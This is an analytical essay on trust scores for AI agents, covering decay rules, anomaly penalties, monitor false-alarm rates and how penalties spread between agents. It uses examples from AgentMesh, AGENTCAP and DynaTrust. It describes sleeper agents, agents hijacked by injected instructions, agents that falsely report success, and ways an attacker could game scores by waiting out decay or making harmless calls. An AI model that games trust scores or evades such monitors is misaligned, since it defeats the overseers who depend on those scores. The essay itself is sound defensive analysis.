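Direct evidence that a track record helps is mixed. Jlassi and colleagues tested their software on a synthetic benchmark in which some sources are more reliable than others. In 12.7% of the cases it decided, the software chose a wrong value although the right one was available. With every source's trust fixed at a neutral 0.5, that error rate rose to 15.5%, and the software could decide only 33% of cases instead of 58%. On real rumours from Twitter, choosing by past reliability alone was right 15.5% of the time, slightly worse than always taking the latest claim (16.0%). These tests measured whether claims were true, not whether agents obeyed rules. They suggest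 that a track record helps when reliability is stable, but nobody has shown that an agent's resistance to attack is stable.

### One score, or one for each kind of task

If `support-7` reads 1,000 tickets without a violation but never issues a refund, a Beta score over all its work would be 0.999, although none of that work shows how it handles refunds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. AgentMesh's five dimensions don't prevent this, because they separate qualities such as compliance and efficiency, not kinds of task, so reading tickets compliantly raises the same score as issuing refunds compliantly.

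Jlassi and colleagues keep a separate score for each domain, so an agent that has earned trust in coding starts at 0.5 the first time it acts in medicine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes replacing the single score with a set of signed credentials, each certifying a particular skill.

Separate scores can keep an agent from ever qualifying for an operation. With a refund score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8, `support-7` can't issue refunds, so it can't build the record it needs to raise that score. The shop could have a person approve the first 16 refunds and count their outcomes, which is enough for a Wilson score of 0.8 if all are clean. That works for daily tasks, but an agent that performs an operation twice a year would take eight years to reach 16.

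If the scores are strictly separate, a violation in one task also doesn't lower the agent's score in another. If an injected instruction makes the agent email a customer's record to a stranger, its refund score stays high, although the same weakness could easily cost the shop money. The shop should probably raise only the score for the task in which the agent behaved well, but lower every score after a serious violation.

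### A threshold that fits the harm

If the score is a probability p that an action is legitimate, the shop can calculate the threshold. Let B be the benefit of a legitimate action and L the loss from a bad one. Allowing the action pays off on average when pB > (1 − p)L, which means:

p > L / (L + B)

If an automatic refund saves the shop $4 of staff time and a wrongful one costs $40, the threshold should be 40/44, or about 0.91, so the shop's 0.8 is too low. If exporting the customer list also saves $4 but could cost $100,000, the threshold should be 0.99996, and an agent would need about 25,000 clean exports in a row to reach it with a Beta score. AgentMesh's total can't be used in this formula because it isn't a probability. A total of 700 points doesn't mean a 70% chance that an action will go well, since part of the total measures how efficiently the agent uses computing power.

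A defender of scores can accept this and still use them for all but the most dangerous actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents with a high reputation standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it recommends access that lasts only as long as the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

A second defence limits what the score may do. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between documents informing a decision and granting authority, and the same distinction applies to trust scores. In `args.amount <= 50.0 && agent.trust >= 0.8`, the score can only withhold a refund that a person has already allowed, but in the tutorial's rule for verified partners, the score itself grants access to everything. KYA is stricter than either, because its live checks don't use the misbehaviour score. Quadri wants to stop past misbehaviour from blocking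 legitimate actions later, but this means an operator has to notice a rising score and step in.

Using the score only to withhold permissions is the safer design, but it still needs the four premises. A manager who would cap refunds at $20 without a score may allow $50 with one, and the safety of the extra $30 then depends on how accurate the score is.

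## Lowering trust as time passes

AgentMesh lowers an agent's trust score while the agent is idle, but AGENTCAP does not. The shop closes on Friday evening, and `support-7` makes no calls for the next 60 hours. Under AGENTCAP, its score is the same on Monday as it was on Friday, because only a normal or abnormal outcome changes the score in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's formulas. AgentMesh subtracts 2 points for every hour since the agent's last positive signal, so `support-7` loses 120 points.

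### What silence is evidence of

Silence suggests that an agent is compromised only if a healthy agent would probably have made a call. Suppose 1 agent in 100 is compromised. A support agent with no tickets at the weekend is silent whether or not it is compromised, so on Monday the chance that it is compromised is still 1%. A monitoring agent should report every two minutes. If a healthy one is silent in 1 of every 1,000 five-minute periods, and a compromised one is silent in half of them, then five minutes of silence raises the chance that it is compromised from 1% to about 83%.

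*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026), a draft Internet standard that expired in October 2026, is based on the principle "Absence is signal". It requires each active agent to send a signed heartbeat at least every two minutes and marks an agent as suspect after five minutes without one. An agent can pause this check for up to an hour by announcing maintenance. Trust decays more slowly in settings where reports are normally rare.

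These rules sensibly judge an agent's silence by what it was expected to send. But the draft also multiplies the trust score by 0.6 when an agent goes quiet in two settings for five minutes, because Pelto thinks such a silence has few innocent explanations. An agent that answers both email and chat would have to keep sending status messages through a quiet lunch hour, or its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.54.

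### Three reasons for time decay

If silence proves nothing by itself, time decay needs another justification. There are three, and they call for different rules.

Old observations may be less informative about an agent's current behavior than new ones. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) studies a common remedy, which multiplies the counts of past successes and violations by a factor r whenever a new outcome arrives. After five clean outcomes, the ordinary Beta score is 0.86, and with r = 0.5 it is 0.75. One violation then lowers the ordinary score to 0.75 and the discounted one to 0.50. The discounted score doesn't change while the agent is idle, though, because the discount is applied only when a new outcome arrives.

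ElSalamouny and colleagues warn that discounting is wrong if the agent's behaviour never changes, since it throws away good evidence. Discounting also limits how much evidence a score can reflect, as SAFEFLOW's window does. At r = 0.9, the discounted record never amounts to more than ten observations, so the Beta score can't exceed 11/12 (about 0.92), which is below the 0.98 that SAFEFLOW requires.

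The software or its surroundings may also have changed. For example, the payment service might have updated its refund tool over the weekend. This is a reason to check the agent after the change, however busy or idle it has been. If the shop knows about the change, it doesn't need to use elapsed time to decide when to check.

Finally, unused access is a needless risk. If `support-7` hasn't issued a refund for three months, its refund permission is mainly useful to someone who takes over the agent. The shop should remove the permission but has no reason to lower the agent's trust score, because the agent did nothing wrong.

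### Points lost by the hour

AgentMesh's loss is linear. With s as the score at the last positive signal and h as the hours since then, the score is:

max(100, s − 2h)

A new agent starts at 500, so a 60-hour weekend leaves it at 380, below the 400 mark where Microsoft suggests warnings and closer monitoring. After 100 hours it reaches 300, and any further loss automatically revokes its credentials. A new agent would therefore lose its credentials if a shop closed on Thursday evening and reopened on Tuesday morning, about 110 hours later. Even an agent with a perfect score of 1,000 falls to 300 in about two weeks.

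The rule is easy to predict, but it lowers the score of an agent with 10,000 clean calls by as much as that of an agent with ten. It is also hard to reconcile with the specification's principle that "only behavioral signals" change a score.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, the project's Rust library, uses a different rule. It multiplies the score by 0.95 every hour and has no floor, so a score of 500 falls below 300 in about ten hours and to 23 over the weekend. A clean call adds 10 points, so an agent needs one roughly every 23 minutes, day and night, to stay at 500.

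The library applies this loss only to agents it has a record for. It gives an unknown agent a score of 500, just enough to count as trusted. An agent with one clean call has 510, but an hour later it has about 485, which is below an unknown agent's score and too low to count as trusted.

### Half-lives, towards zero or towards neutral

The Rust library's rule is a case of exponential decay, which removes a fixed share of the score in each period:

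score(t) = s × e^(−λt)

The half-life, the time in which the score halves, is ln 2 / λ. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes this formula for skills, the third-party extensions that give an agent new abilities. At the default λ of 0.01 per day, the half-life is 69 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after 69 days. The decay is measured from the skill's last update, no matter how often agents use the skill. After each update, the software reassesses the skill and the decay restarts.

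This rule makes sense if the concern is that a skill's surroundings change, since an unmaintained skill accumulates unpatched flaws. But the top level, "formally verified", requires a score of 0.75, and even a skill that starts with a perfect score falls below that after 29 days without an update, even though a proof about its code remains valid while the code is unchanged. The rule also gives publishers a reason to release trivial updates every month.

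For an agent's conduct, zero is an odd place to end up, because it is the score of an agent that always misbehaves. *ReputationChain* (2026), a scoring system for supply chains, rejects decay to zero because it "would treat inactivity as if it were failure". Its scores drift towards a neutral value instead, as do those of Jlassi and colleagues, who use 0.5 and a half-life of 30 days:

score(t) = 0.5 + (s − 0.5) × 2^(−t/30)

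A score of 0.9 becomes 0.7 after a month and 0.6 after two. Under this rule, an agent at 0.9 would fall below the shop's 0.8 threshold for refunds after about 12 idle days. However, a distrusted agent at 0.1 would rise to 0.3 after an idle month.

| Rule | 0.9 after 60 hours | 0.9 after 30 days | 0.9 after a year | 0.1 after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentMesh, 2 points an hour (score divided by 1,000) | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
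| AgentMesh in Rust, × 0.95 an hour (same scale) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Towards zero, 0.01 a day | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Towards 0.5, half-life 30 days | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

There is a good statistical reason for trust scores to drift towards neutral. Suppose an unnoticed change that makes the old record useless has the same small chance c of happening each day. After t days, the record still applies with probability e^(−ct). If it no longer applies, the best guess is the score of a new agent, 0.5. Averaging the old score and 0.5, weighted by these probabilities, gives the formula that Jlassi and colleagues use. Their 30-day half-life is equivalent to assuming one such change every 43 days on average. The same reasoning would make scores decay to zero only if every change made the agent fail every time.

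It also explains why the distrusted agent's score rises, since an unnoticed change may have fixed the agent. But an attacker who controls the agent can wait for the score to rise. Waiting never lifts it above 0.5, so the shop's refund rule would still hold, but a rule that isolates agents below 0.3 would release this one after a month. The shop could let time lower scores but never raise them. An agent with a bad start would then need another way to raise its score, such as passing a test.

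*ReputationChain* slows the drift as evidence accumulates by dividing the decay rate by 1 + κV, where V is the number of verified interactions. If κ is 0.01, then 1,000 interactions stretch a 30-day half-life to 330 days. After a month, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.88 and a score of 0.1 rises to only 0.12. This may protect a long record too much, because if the software has changed, 1,000 outcomes from before the change are no better a guide than ten.

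### Agents that are idle by design

Suppose the shop's `audit-1` checks the accounts every January. By the following January, every rule in the table would have erased the agent's record. An agent that did a faultless audit would have almost the same score as one that leaked the accounts, so a threshold would either admit both or lock out both.

Time decay is harder to apply to an emergency agent such as `freeze-1`, which stops all refunds when the payment service detects fraud. In a year without fraud it never acts, so it would lose its permission long before the shop needed it. A weekly drill would supply real evidence, but in Microsoft's tutorial a positive signal adds only 5 points, while the agent loses 336 in a week. Pelto's slower decay for rare activities would work better. However, Pelto admits that an agent could build up trust where decay is slow and then use it in a busier setting,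 because the draft keeps one score per agent.

Time decay also gives developers a reason to make needless calls. One positive signal every two and a half hours offsets AgentMesh's decay. If the host records every successful call as positive, a developer could schedule a `read_ticket` call every two hours to avoid Monday-morning lockouts. The calls would keep the score up but show only that the timer works. Scheduling `lookup_customer` instead would also expose personal data for no purpose.

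Pelto foresees agents that request checks on trivial content to stop their trust from decaying. The draft requires 50 to 200 milliseconds of computing for each request and limits an agent to one request a minute. This might stop someone who runs thousands of fake agents, but a single agent uses at most 0.3% of a processor's time to meet the requirement. The shop would do better to count only calls tied to a ticket that a customer opened.

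### Widening the uncertainty

A chess player who returns after a year may have become better or worse. The Glicko rating system leaves the player's rating alone and widens its margin of error, the rating deviation (RD). doc.surf's *glicko rating system* gives the rule:

RD = min(√(RD₀² + c²t), 350)

Here t is the number of rating periods since the last game, c sets how fast uncertainty grows, and 350 is the uncertainty of an unrated player. If c is 35, an uncertainty of 50 grows to 131 after 12 idle periods.

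A shop could do something similar with the Wilson lower bound by halving the weight of an agent's record for every 30 idle days. For an agent with 100 clean outcomes out of 100, the bound starts at 0.96 and falls to 0.87 after 60 idle days and 0.76 after 90. For an agent with only 10 clean outcomes out of 100, it falls from 0.06 to 0.02 after 90 idle days. This is probably the best form of time decay for a score that is compared with a threshold, because the good agent loses access gradually and the bad one gains nothing by waiting.

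*A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes a model that lowers trust and adds uncertainty at every step. With the reported forgetting factor of 0.85, an estimate of 0.9 falls to roughly 0.77 after one step and 0.65 after two. With a factor of 1, the estimate would stay the same and only the uncertainty would grow.

### Expiring the permission or testing again

To remove unused access, the shop can write the time limit into the policy and leave the score out of it:

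```
tool.name == "issue_refund" &&
now - agent.last_refund < duration("720h")
```

After 30 days without a refund, this condition blocks refunds until a manager restores the permission. It blocks nothing else. AgentMesh's credentials last 15 minutes by default, which limits what someone can do with a stolen one. But the agent can get a new credential, so its permission doesn't lapse.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits tied to the task, such as a maximum number of uses or expiry when the task ends, because a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. It also warns that asking for approval too often tires people until they grant a broad "remember my approval". The shop could grant `audit-1` the permission on 2 January and end it on 31 January.

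Expiry says nothing about whether an agent still behaves well, but a new test can. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) counts decay from an agent's last certification, so being busy doesn't keep the score up. It adds random audits, whose probability at each step grows with the time since the last one:

p = 1 − e^(−μ(t − t_last))

With one step a day and μ at 0.01, the chance of an audit is 1% on the first day and 26% on the thirtieth, and more than half of agents face an audit within 12 days. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, although the paper says it starts slowly and then accelerates. At 0.01 a day, a score loses 26% of its starting value in the first 30 days and 19% in the next 30. A plain expiry date is a better choice for a designer who wants recent certificates to keep nearly their full value.

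Tests suit both idle agents. `audit-1` can take one in December, and `freeze-1` can take one every month in a copy of the payment system, because there is no time to test it during an emergency. However, a pass is evidence only about the situations in the test.

### Where the rates come from

None of these decay rates for agents is based on records of how agents behave after a break. Microsoft calls its 2 points an hour a default, and Jlassi and colleagues don't derive their 30-day figure or test other values. Bhardwaj says 0.01 a day "aligns" with a finding that unmaintained software packages are more likely to contain unpatched flaws after three to six months. That finding supports some decay but doesn't establish that specific rate.

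ElSalamouny and colleagues found no basis in the literature for choosing r. One earlier proposal set r = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of observations over which behaviour stays steady, but gave no way to estimate m. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) presents a method that automatically adjusts the discount to how changeable an agent's behaviour has been. This method uses data, but it needs fresh observations, which an idle agent doesn't provide.

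Chess ratings are better grounded, because the defaults in R Documentation's *glicko {PlayerRatings}* are roughly optimised on real chess results. A later version of Glicko, *glicko boost*, lets uncertainty grow a little more slowly for stronger players, whose strength is more stable on average.

The closest test in access control is a simulation. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) varied how fast a web application discounts old evidence about who may open which record. With no decay, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 60.43%. A decay rate of 10⁻⁶ per time unit left the score unchanged, while 10⁻⁵ lowered it to 56.63% and raised the false-positive rate to 33.65%. All evidence expired after 150,000 time units, when the slower rate had reduced its weight by 14% and the faster rate by 78%. No decay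 rate did better than no decay, and the paper concludes that the rate should follow the expected lifetime of the evidence.

To set a trust decay rate for agents, a company would need to record how long each agent was idle, whether its software changed while it was idle, and how an independent judge rated its first action afterwards. It could then compare violation rates after long and short breaks. To reliably tell a 2% violation rate from a 1% rate, it would need data from about 2,300 breaks of each kind. The shop's twenty support agents could return from a month's break at most 240 times a year, so collecting enough data would take almost ten years. A vendor with 10,000 agents could collect enough in a month if a quarter of them went idle.

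If the vendor enforces decay, it can't see how an agent that loses access after a break would have behaved. To collect the data it needs, the vendor would have to compute the decayed scores without acting on them, at least for calls that can do little harm.

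## Lowering trust after anomalous behaviour

When `support-7` looked up forty customers who had no ticket on Tuesday, its trust score fell from 0.85 to 0.70. Unlike time decay, this drop followed an event that someone can examine. The right penalty depends on how likely such an event is to indicate a problem and how serious that problem would be.

### Violations, anomalies and harm

| Event | Example in the shop | What the shop knows | Sensible first response |
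| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy violation | `support-7` requests a $55 refund under a $50 cap | The agent asked for something forbidden, and the engine refused | A small penalty that grows with repetition |
| Statistical anomaly | `support-7` sends three times its usual number of emails | Its behaviour has changed, for an unknown reason | A pause or a review |
| Confirmed harm | A stranger receives a customer's record | Somebody has checked that the damage happened | Withdrawal of the permission and an investigation |

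A violation is easy to establish from the engine's log, but it may be an honest mistake, and the engine will have blocked the call. An anomaly may be the start of an attack, or it may have a harmless cause, such as a sale. A call can also cause harm even if every rule permitted it and no detector flagged it.

A single penalty can't suit every anomaly, because one small enough for a $55 slip lets an agent that leaks a customer's record keep its access, while one large enough for the leak removes an agent's access over the slip. AGENTCAP deducts the same share of the score for a refused request as for a completed call that the host labels anomalous. KYA handles this better by grading its penalties from 2 to 15 points.

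Microsoft's AgentMesh tutorial at first treats the events separately, so that a failed task, a policy violation and an attempt to cross a security boundary each lower a different one of the five trust dimensions. A separate anomaly monitor quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 refused capabilities. The monitor doesn't change the trust score unless a developer connects the two.

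The tutorial's sample code for this connection records each quarantine as a policy violation. If the payment service goes down and 20 refund calls fail, `support-7` gets a violation for an outage it didn't cause. The code also checks for quarantine after every call, so each further call it handles during the 15-minute quarantine adds another violation. Five violations would lower a perfect compliance score from 100 to 59.

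### Comparing the last hour with the last month

AgentMesh also has a statistical detector, which compares the mix of actions in an agent's last hour with the mix over the previous 30 days. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is action a's share of the last hour's calls, and Q(a) is its share of the baseline. If the two mixes are identical, the divergence is 0. Microsoft sets the default alarm threshold at 0.5 and requires at least five calls in each period.

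Suppose the shop introduces the `report_damage` tool, and `support-7` uses it once among ten calls in an hour. The tool's share of the baseline is zero, which would make the divergence infinite, so AgentMesh adds a constant of 10⁻¹⁰. The new tool then contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰), or 2.07. If the other nine calls follow their usual proportions, they subtract about 0.09. One legitimate call therefore brings the total to 1.98, four times the alarm line.

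Most of that number comes from the constant. Microsoft calls this step Laplace smoothing, which usually adds 1 to every count. With a baseline of 1,000 calls, adding 1 would give about 0.37, which would not set off the alarm. With Microsoft's constant, a single new action sets off the alarm in any hour with 36 calls or fewer. When the shop gives all twenty support agents a new tool on the same morning, most of them could trigger alarms by noon.

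Quiet hours cause false alarms too. Suppose an agent's calls are normally 40% ticket reads, 30% lookups, 20% emails and 10% refunds. If it makes only five calls in an hour, drawn at random from that mix, the divergence exceeds 0.5 about 23% of the time.

The detector would have missed Tuesday's forty lookups, though. If the agent also made 60 ordinary calls in that hour, lookups rose from 30% to 58% of the total, and the divergence was only 0.17. The detector counts the names of actions and ignores their arguments, so it treats a $900 refund the same as a $40 refund. It also doesn't test an agent that makes only four calls at three in the morning.

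An alarm from this detector doesn't lower the score by itself. AgentMesh creates an alert and runs the functions the developer has registered for it. If one of those functions fails, the specification requires the software to ignore the failure silently, so a planned penalty might never take effect. Because legitimate work would often trigger the detector, the shop should send these alerts to a person.

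### AGENTCAP's rule and its sweep

AGENTCAP, in contrast, changes the score after every outcome. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use two formulas for a score t between 0 and 1:

t′ = t + r(1 − t) after a normal outcome

t′ = t(1 − d) after an anomalous one

By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes 30% of the score. Three anomalies in a row lower a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, the agent can no longer write or change anything, and after the third, AGENTCAP isolates it.

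Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 configurations to see how much these settings matter, varying the starting score, d, r and the two thresholds one at a time. AGENTCAP isolated the misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the configuration. By the formula, isolation takes ten anomalies if d is only 0.1. Each trial also included one legitimate request, which AGENTCAP authorised in every configuration.

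The sweep measures how quickly a misbehaving agent loses access. It doesn't measure how often false alarms would cause an honest agent to lose access, because every trial contained repeated anomalies and none followed an honest agent whose normal work the host sometimes mislabelled.

This gap is more serious because AGENTCAP counts a refusal at any stage as an anomaly, including a refusal because the score is too low. Suppose a refund requires a score of 0.8, and a single false alarm drops `support-7` from 0.8 to 0.56. Under the published rules, AGENTCAP then refuses the next customer's legitimate refund, which lowers the score to 0.392. A second legitimate refund attempt lowers it to 0.274, and AGENTCAP isolates the agent.

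This loop would break if the score did not count refusals caused by low trust. The score already reflects the event that lowered it, and an agent asking again for a permission it used to have is weak evidence of further misbehaviour.

### What false alarms do to an honest agent

Even without that loop, false alarms set a limit on how high an honest agent's score can stay. Let q be the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate actions that the host wrongly records as anomalous. From a score of t, the expected next score is:

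(1 − q)(t + r(1 − t)) + q × t(1 − d)

In the long run the average stops moving, so this expression equals t. Solving for t gives:

long-run average = (1 − q)r / ((1 − q)r + qd)

The figures below are calculations from AGENTCAP's published defaults. Nobody has measured them on running agents.

| False alarm rate | Long-run average score of an honest agent |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 0.83% | 0.80 |
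| 1% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.39 |

With one false alarm per 100 actions, an agent that never does anything wrong has an average score below the 0.8 it needs for a refund. The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the agent keeps working. In practice, its score would soon fall below 0.3, and the agent would then be isolated and unable to build up normal outcomes.

Trust recovers slowly after a false alarm. An agent that had a trust score of 0.8 needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to return to it. If 1% of normal outcomes trigger a false alarm, the agent has a 45% chance of getting through all 79 without another one.

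The average depends on the ratio of d to r, which is 30 in AGENTCAP. To keep an honest agent's average at 0.95 with 1% false alarms, the ratio would have to be about 5. The shop could cut d to 0.052, but isolating a new agent would then take 19 anomalies in a row instead of 3. It could instead raise r to 0.058, so that 14 normal outcomes restore the trust lost to a false alarm, but an attacker in control of the agent could also make 14 harmless calls. Reducing false alarms is the only change that doesn't also help the attacker.

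### How often monitors are wrong

Few teams have measured false alarms in agent monitoring, and most of those count them per run (one attempt at a whole task). *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports another team's replay of recorded runs against general-purpose monitoring rules. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If a run has ten calls and false alarms are independent, that is about 3.4% per call. At that rate, AGENTCAP's formula gives an honest agent a long-run average of 0.49.

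An alarm from such rules is weak evidence of a successful attack. If 1 run in 100 contains one, an alarm raises the chance that this run does from 1% to 2.4%. That is too little to justify cutting an agent's trust by 30%, though a quick look at the run might be worthwhile.

Narrower monitors also have problems. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that report success on a task they have failed. When the detector flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false reports, but half of its alarms are wrong, so it flags about 5% of the runs that contain no false report. The paper presents the detector as a way to choose runs for human review and describes it as too imprecise to act alone.

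A monitor that raises few alarms can also be useless. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that steps in after the second tool error. It fired on 3.2% of runs in which the experimenters corrupted tool calls but kept them valid in form, and on 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without corruption. A penalty based on this monitor would affect corrupted and uncorrupted runs about equally often.

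The best figure comes from an exact check rather than a statistical one. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.16%. It caught 46% of the cases in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. But a malformed result is usually the tool's fault, so it is a good reason to stop the run but not to lower the agent's trust score.

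There is even less data from the field. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) followed a monitor in a production agent system for 12 days with enforcement switched on. The monitor raised no alarms, so the share of correct alarms could not be calculated. This suggests that the monitor wouldn't raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real failure.

### Giving an agent's history some weight

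One response to unreliable alarms is to wait for several before acting. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply this to sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them malicious. A small model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. If the instruction looks doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on it, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The verdict then updates the sender's score:

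α′ = α + ω after a safe instruction

β′ = β + ωΨ after an unsafe one

trust = α / (α + β)

This is the Beta score with unequal weights. The weight ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ, which is much larger than 1, makes an unsafe instruction count for more than a safe one. When an agent's trust falls below a threshold such as 0.3, DynaTrust isolates the agent and starts a replacement with a clean memory.

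Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks in four multi-agent frameworks with five language models, mixing five ordinary tasks with every adversarial one.

| | No defence | Isolate after one failed check | DynaTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks stopped by the defence | 0% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged | – | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 85.4% | 66.5% | 84.9% |

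Waiting for more evidence let through slightly more attacks but saved nearly all the ordinary work that immediate isolation destroyed. Li and colleagues also tested DynaTrust with and without the changing trust scores. Using the scores stopped about 5 to 21 percentage points more attacks and reduced false positives by 2 to 8 points, depending on the framework and model. This is better evidence that a trust score can help than AGENTCAP's tests, which never isolated the effect of its score. However, the test conditions favoured trust scores because the same agents attacked repeatedly, so past attacks predicted future ones. An agent that causes harm only once would have no earlier attacks to lower its score.

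Waiting also gives a malicious agent more time to act. In a 100-turn case study with 20 attacks, the malicious agent's score first dropped sharply around turn 7, but DynaTrust didn't isolate it until turn 69. That delay is tolerable only if something else checks each instruction in the meantime, as the jury does here.

Li and colleagues say that a single malicious action can make trust collapse, but by their formula this depends on the length of the agent's record. If Ψ is 10, ω is 1 and both counts start at 1, trust in an agent with 10 safe instructions falls below 0.3 after 3 unsafe ones. With 100 safe instructions it takes 24 unsafe ones, and with 1,000 it takes 234.

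Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, makes this protection explicit. SuperLocalMemory is a shared memory for agents, and it blocks an agent from writing when its trust falls below 0.3. After n earlier signals, a new signal of size δ changes the score by:

δ / (1 + 0.01n)

An agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, and flagged content has a δ of −0.03. A new agent would lose its write access after 27 flagged entries. An agent with 1,000 good entries would lose it after about 290, and one with 10,000 after about 2,650. A long good record should make the shop slower to believe that an agent has always been bad, but it is much weaker evidence about whether someone took control of the agent this morning.

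Bhardwaj reports that a sleeper agent's trust fell by 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249, when it performed 100 normal operations followed by 100 malicious ones. Because the test used a Beta score and a short history, it doesn't show how the damped formula above would treat an agent with 10,000 good entries.

### Penalties that fade and penalties that don't

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose a score for the tools that agents use to run telephone networks. It starts at 100 and loses points for five kinds of evidence, each with its own weight. One of them is an anomaly penalty that fades with time:

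penalty = min(100, Σ 100 × e^(−(t − tⱼ)/λ))

Here tⱼ is the time of an anomaly, and λ sets how fast the penalty fades. With the weight of 0.2 in Sharma and colleagues' worked example, a new anomaly subtracts 20 points. If λ is one day, the penalty shrinks to 7 points after a day and 1 point after three.

Because of the upper limit of 100, ten anomalies at once lower a tool's score by the same 20 points as one, although the loss takes longer to fade. Anomalies alone can therefore never push a tool below 80, and closer monitoring begins only below 70. Closer monitoring thus also requires a second kind of evidence, such as worse network performance, which is sensible when the alarms are statistical.

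The same arithmetic works much less well for violations. If a tool touches equipment outside its declared scope, the penalty stays until an operator acknowledges it or a quarantine period ends. But the other weights in the example leave at most 25 points for the penalty, so a tool with an otherwise clean record would still score 75 and remain fully trusted.

Sharma and colleagues also avoid counting one cause twice. If a single action makes a tool's recommendations drift and harms network performance within 60 seconds, only the larger penalty applies. In their simulation, this reduced needless changes of trust level from 0.31 to 0.19 per event. Microsoft's sample code turns one quarantine into many violations, so it could use such a rule.

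Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an auditing tool at the other extreme. AgentTrust sends test questions to an agent and compares the answers and tool calls with the skills the agent declares. If the agent calls an undeclared tool even once, its whole trust score becomes zero. If it uses a declared tool for a question outside its scope, it loses half the score for that answer. Tool calls that fail because of a technical fault don't count, so an outage like the shop's wouldn't lower the agent's score.

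The score is set to zero because the answer alone may not show what the agent did. In one of Red Hat's examples, a weather agent politely refuses a question outside its scope. Its answer scores well, but the log shows that it called an undeclared tool before refusing. Averaging that call with a hundred good answers would barely lower the score.

A rule this strict needs nearly perfect evidence. In AgentTrust, a language model decides whether a tool fits the declared skills. If that model were wrong in 1% of tests, an honest agent would have a 63% chance of scoring zero at least once in 100 tests. The rule suits an audit before deployment, when someone can check the result before it affects customers. At run time, an enforcement point can refuse the undeclared tool instead.

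The table shows how much one bad event would lower an agent's score under each of the four rules that keep a running score. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | After 10 clean outcomes | After 1,000 clean outcomes | How the score recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTCAP | 0.82 to 0.57 | 1.00 to 0.70 | Slowly, through normal outcomes |
| DynaTrust, with Ψ = 10 | 0.92 to 0.50 | 1.00 to 0.99 | Through safe instructions |
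| SuperLocalMemory, flagged content | 1.00 to 0.97 | 1.00 to 1.00 | Through good entries |
| Telecom proposal, anomaly | 1.00 to 0.80 | 1.00 to 0.80 | With time |

For the shop, a temporary or fading penalty fits anomalies best, because nobody yet knows what they mean. Confirmed harm should lower an agent's trust by the same amount however long its record is, and the reduction should last until a person has found the cause.

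### Passing penalties to other agents

AgentMesh also lowers the scores of agents that have worked with the offender. The offender loses 100 points times the severity of the event, which runs from 0 to 1. An agent at a distance of k contacts, up to two, loses:

severity × w × 0.3 × 100 × 0.5^k

The interaction weight w grows with the number of interactions between two agents and reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 interactions. In Microsoft's example, a violation of severity 0.5 lowers one agent's trust score by 50 points and its direct contact's by 7.5. The formula gives 7.5 if w is 1, but the example records only two interactions.

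These losses add up when many agents share a contact. Suppose `router-1` hands tickets to all twenty support agents, every w is 1, and each support agent commits one such violation in a week. `router-1` loses 150 points without doing anything wrong. Each support agent loses 50 points for its own violation and 71 for violations by the other nineteen, even if it has never dealt with them directly.

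Spreading a penalty makes sense when the contact is more likely to misbehave. If an injected instruction takes over `support-7`, any message it then sends to `courier-1` may carry the instruction. A graph of influence like the one Palumbo and colleagues build can show whether such a message exists. `router-1` sent messages to `support-7` but received none from it, so the instruction could not have reached `router-1` that way. AgentMesh's formula doesn't account for the direction of messages.

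Two agents can also fail for the same reason without ever exchanging a message. If `support-7` fails because of a faulty model update, `support-8` should be checked too, because it runs the same model. An agent that delegates work may also deserve part of its helper's penalty, as in KYA, because it chose the helper. A count of past interactions captures neither relationship, and it lets an attacker who controls one agent harm others by provoking penalties.

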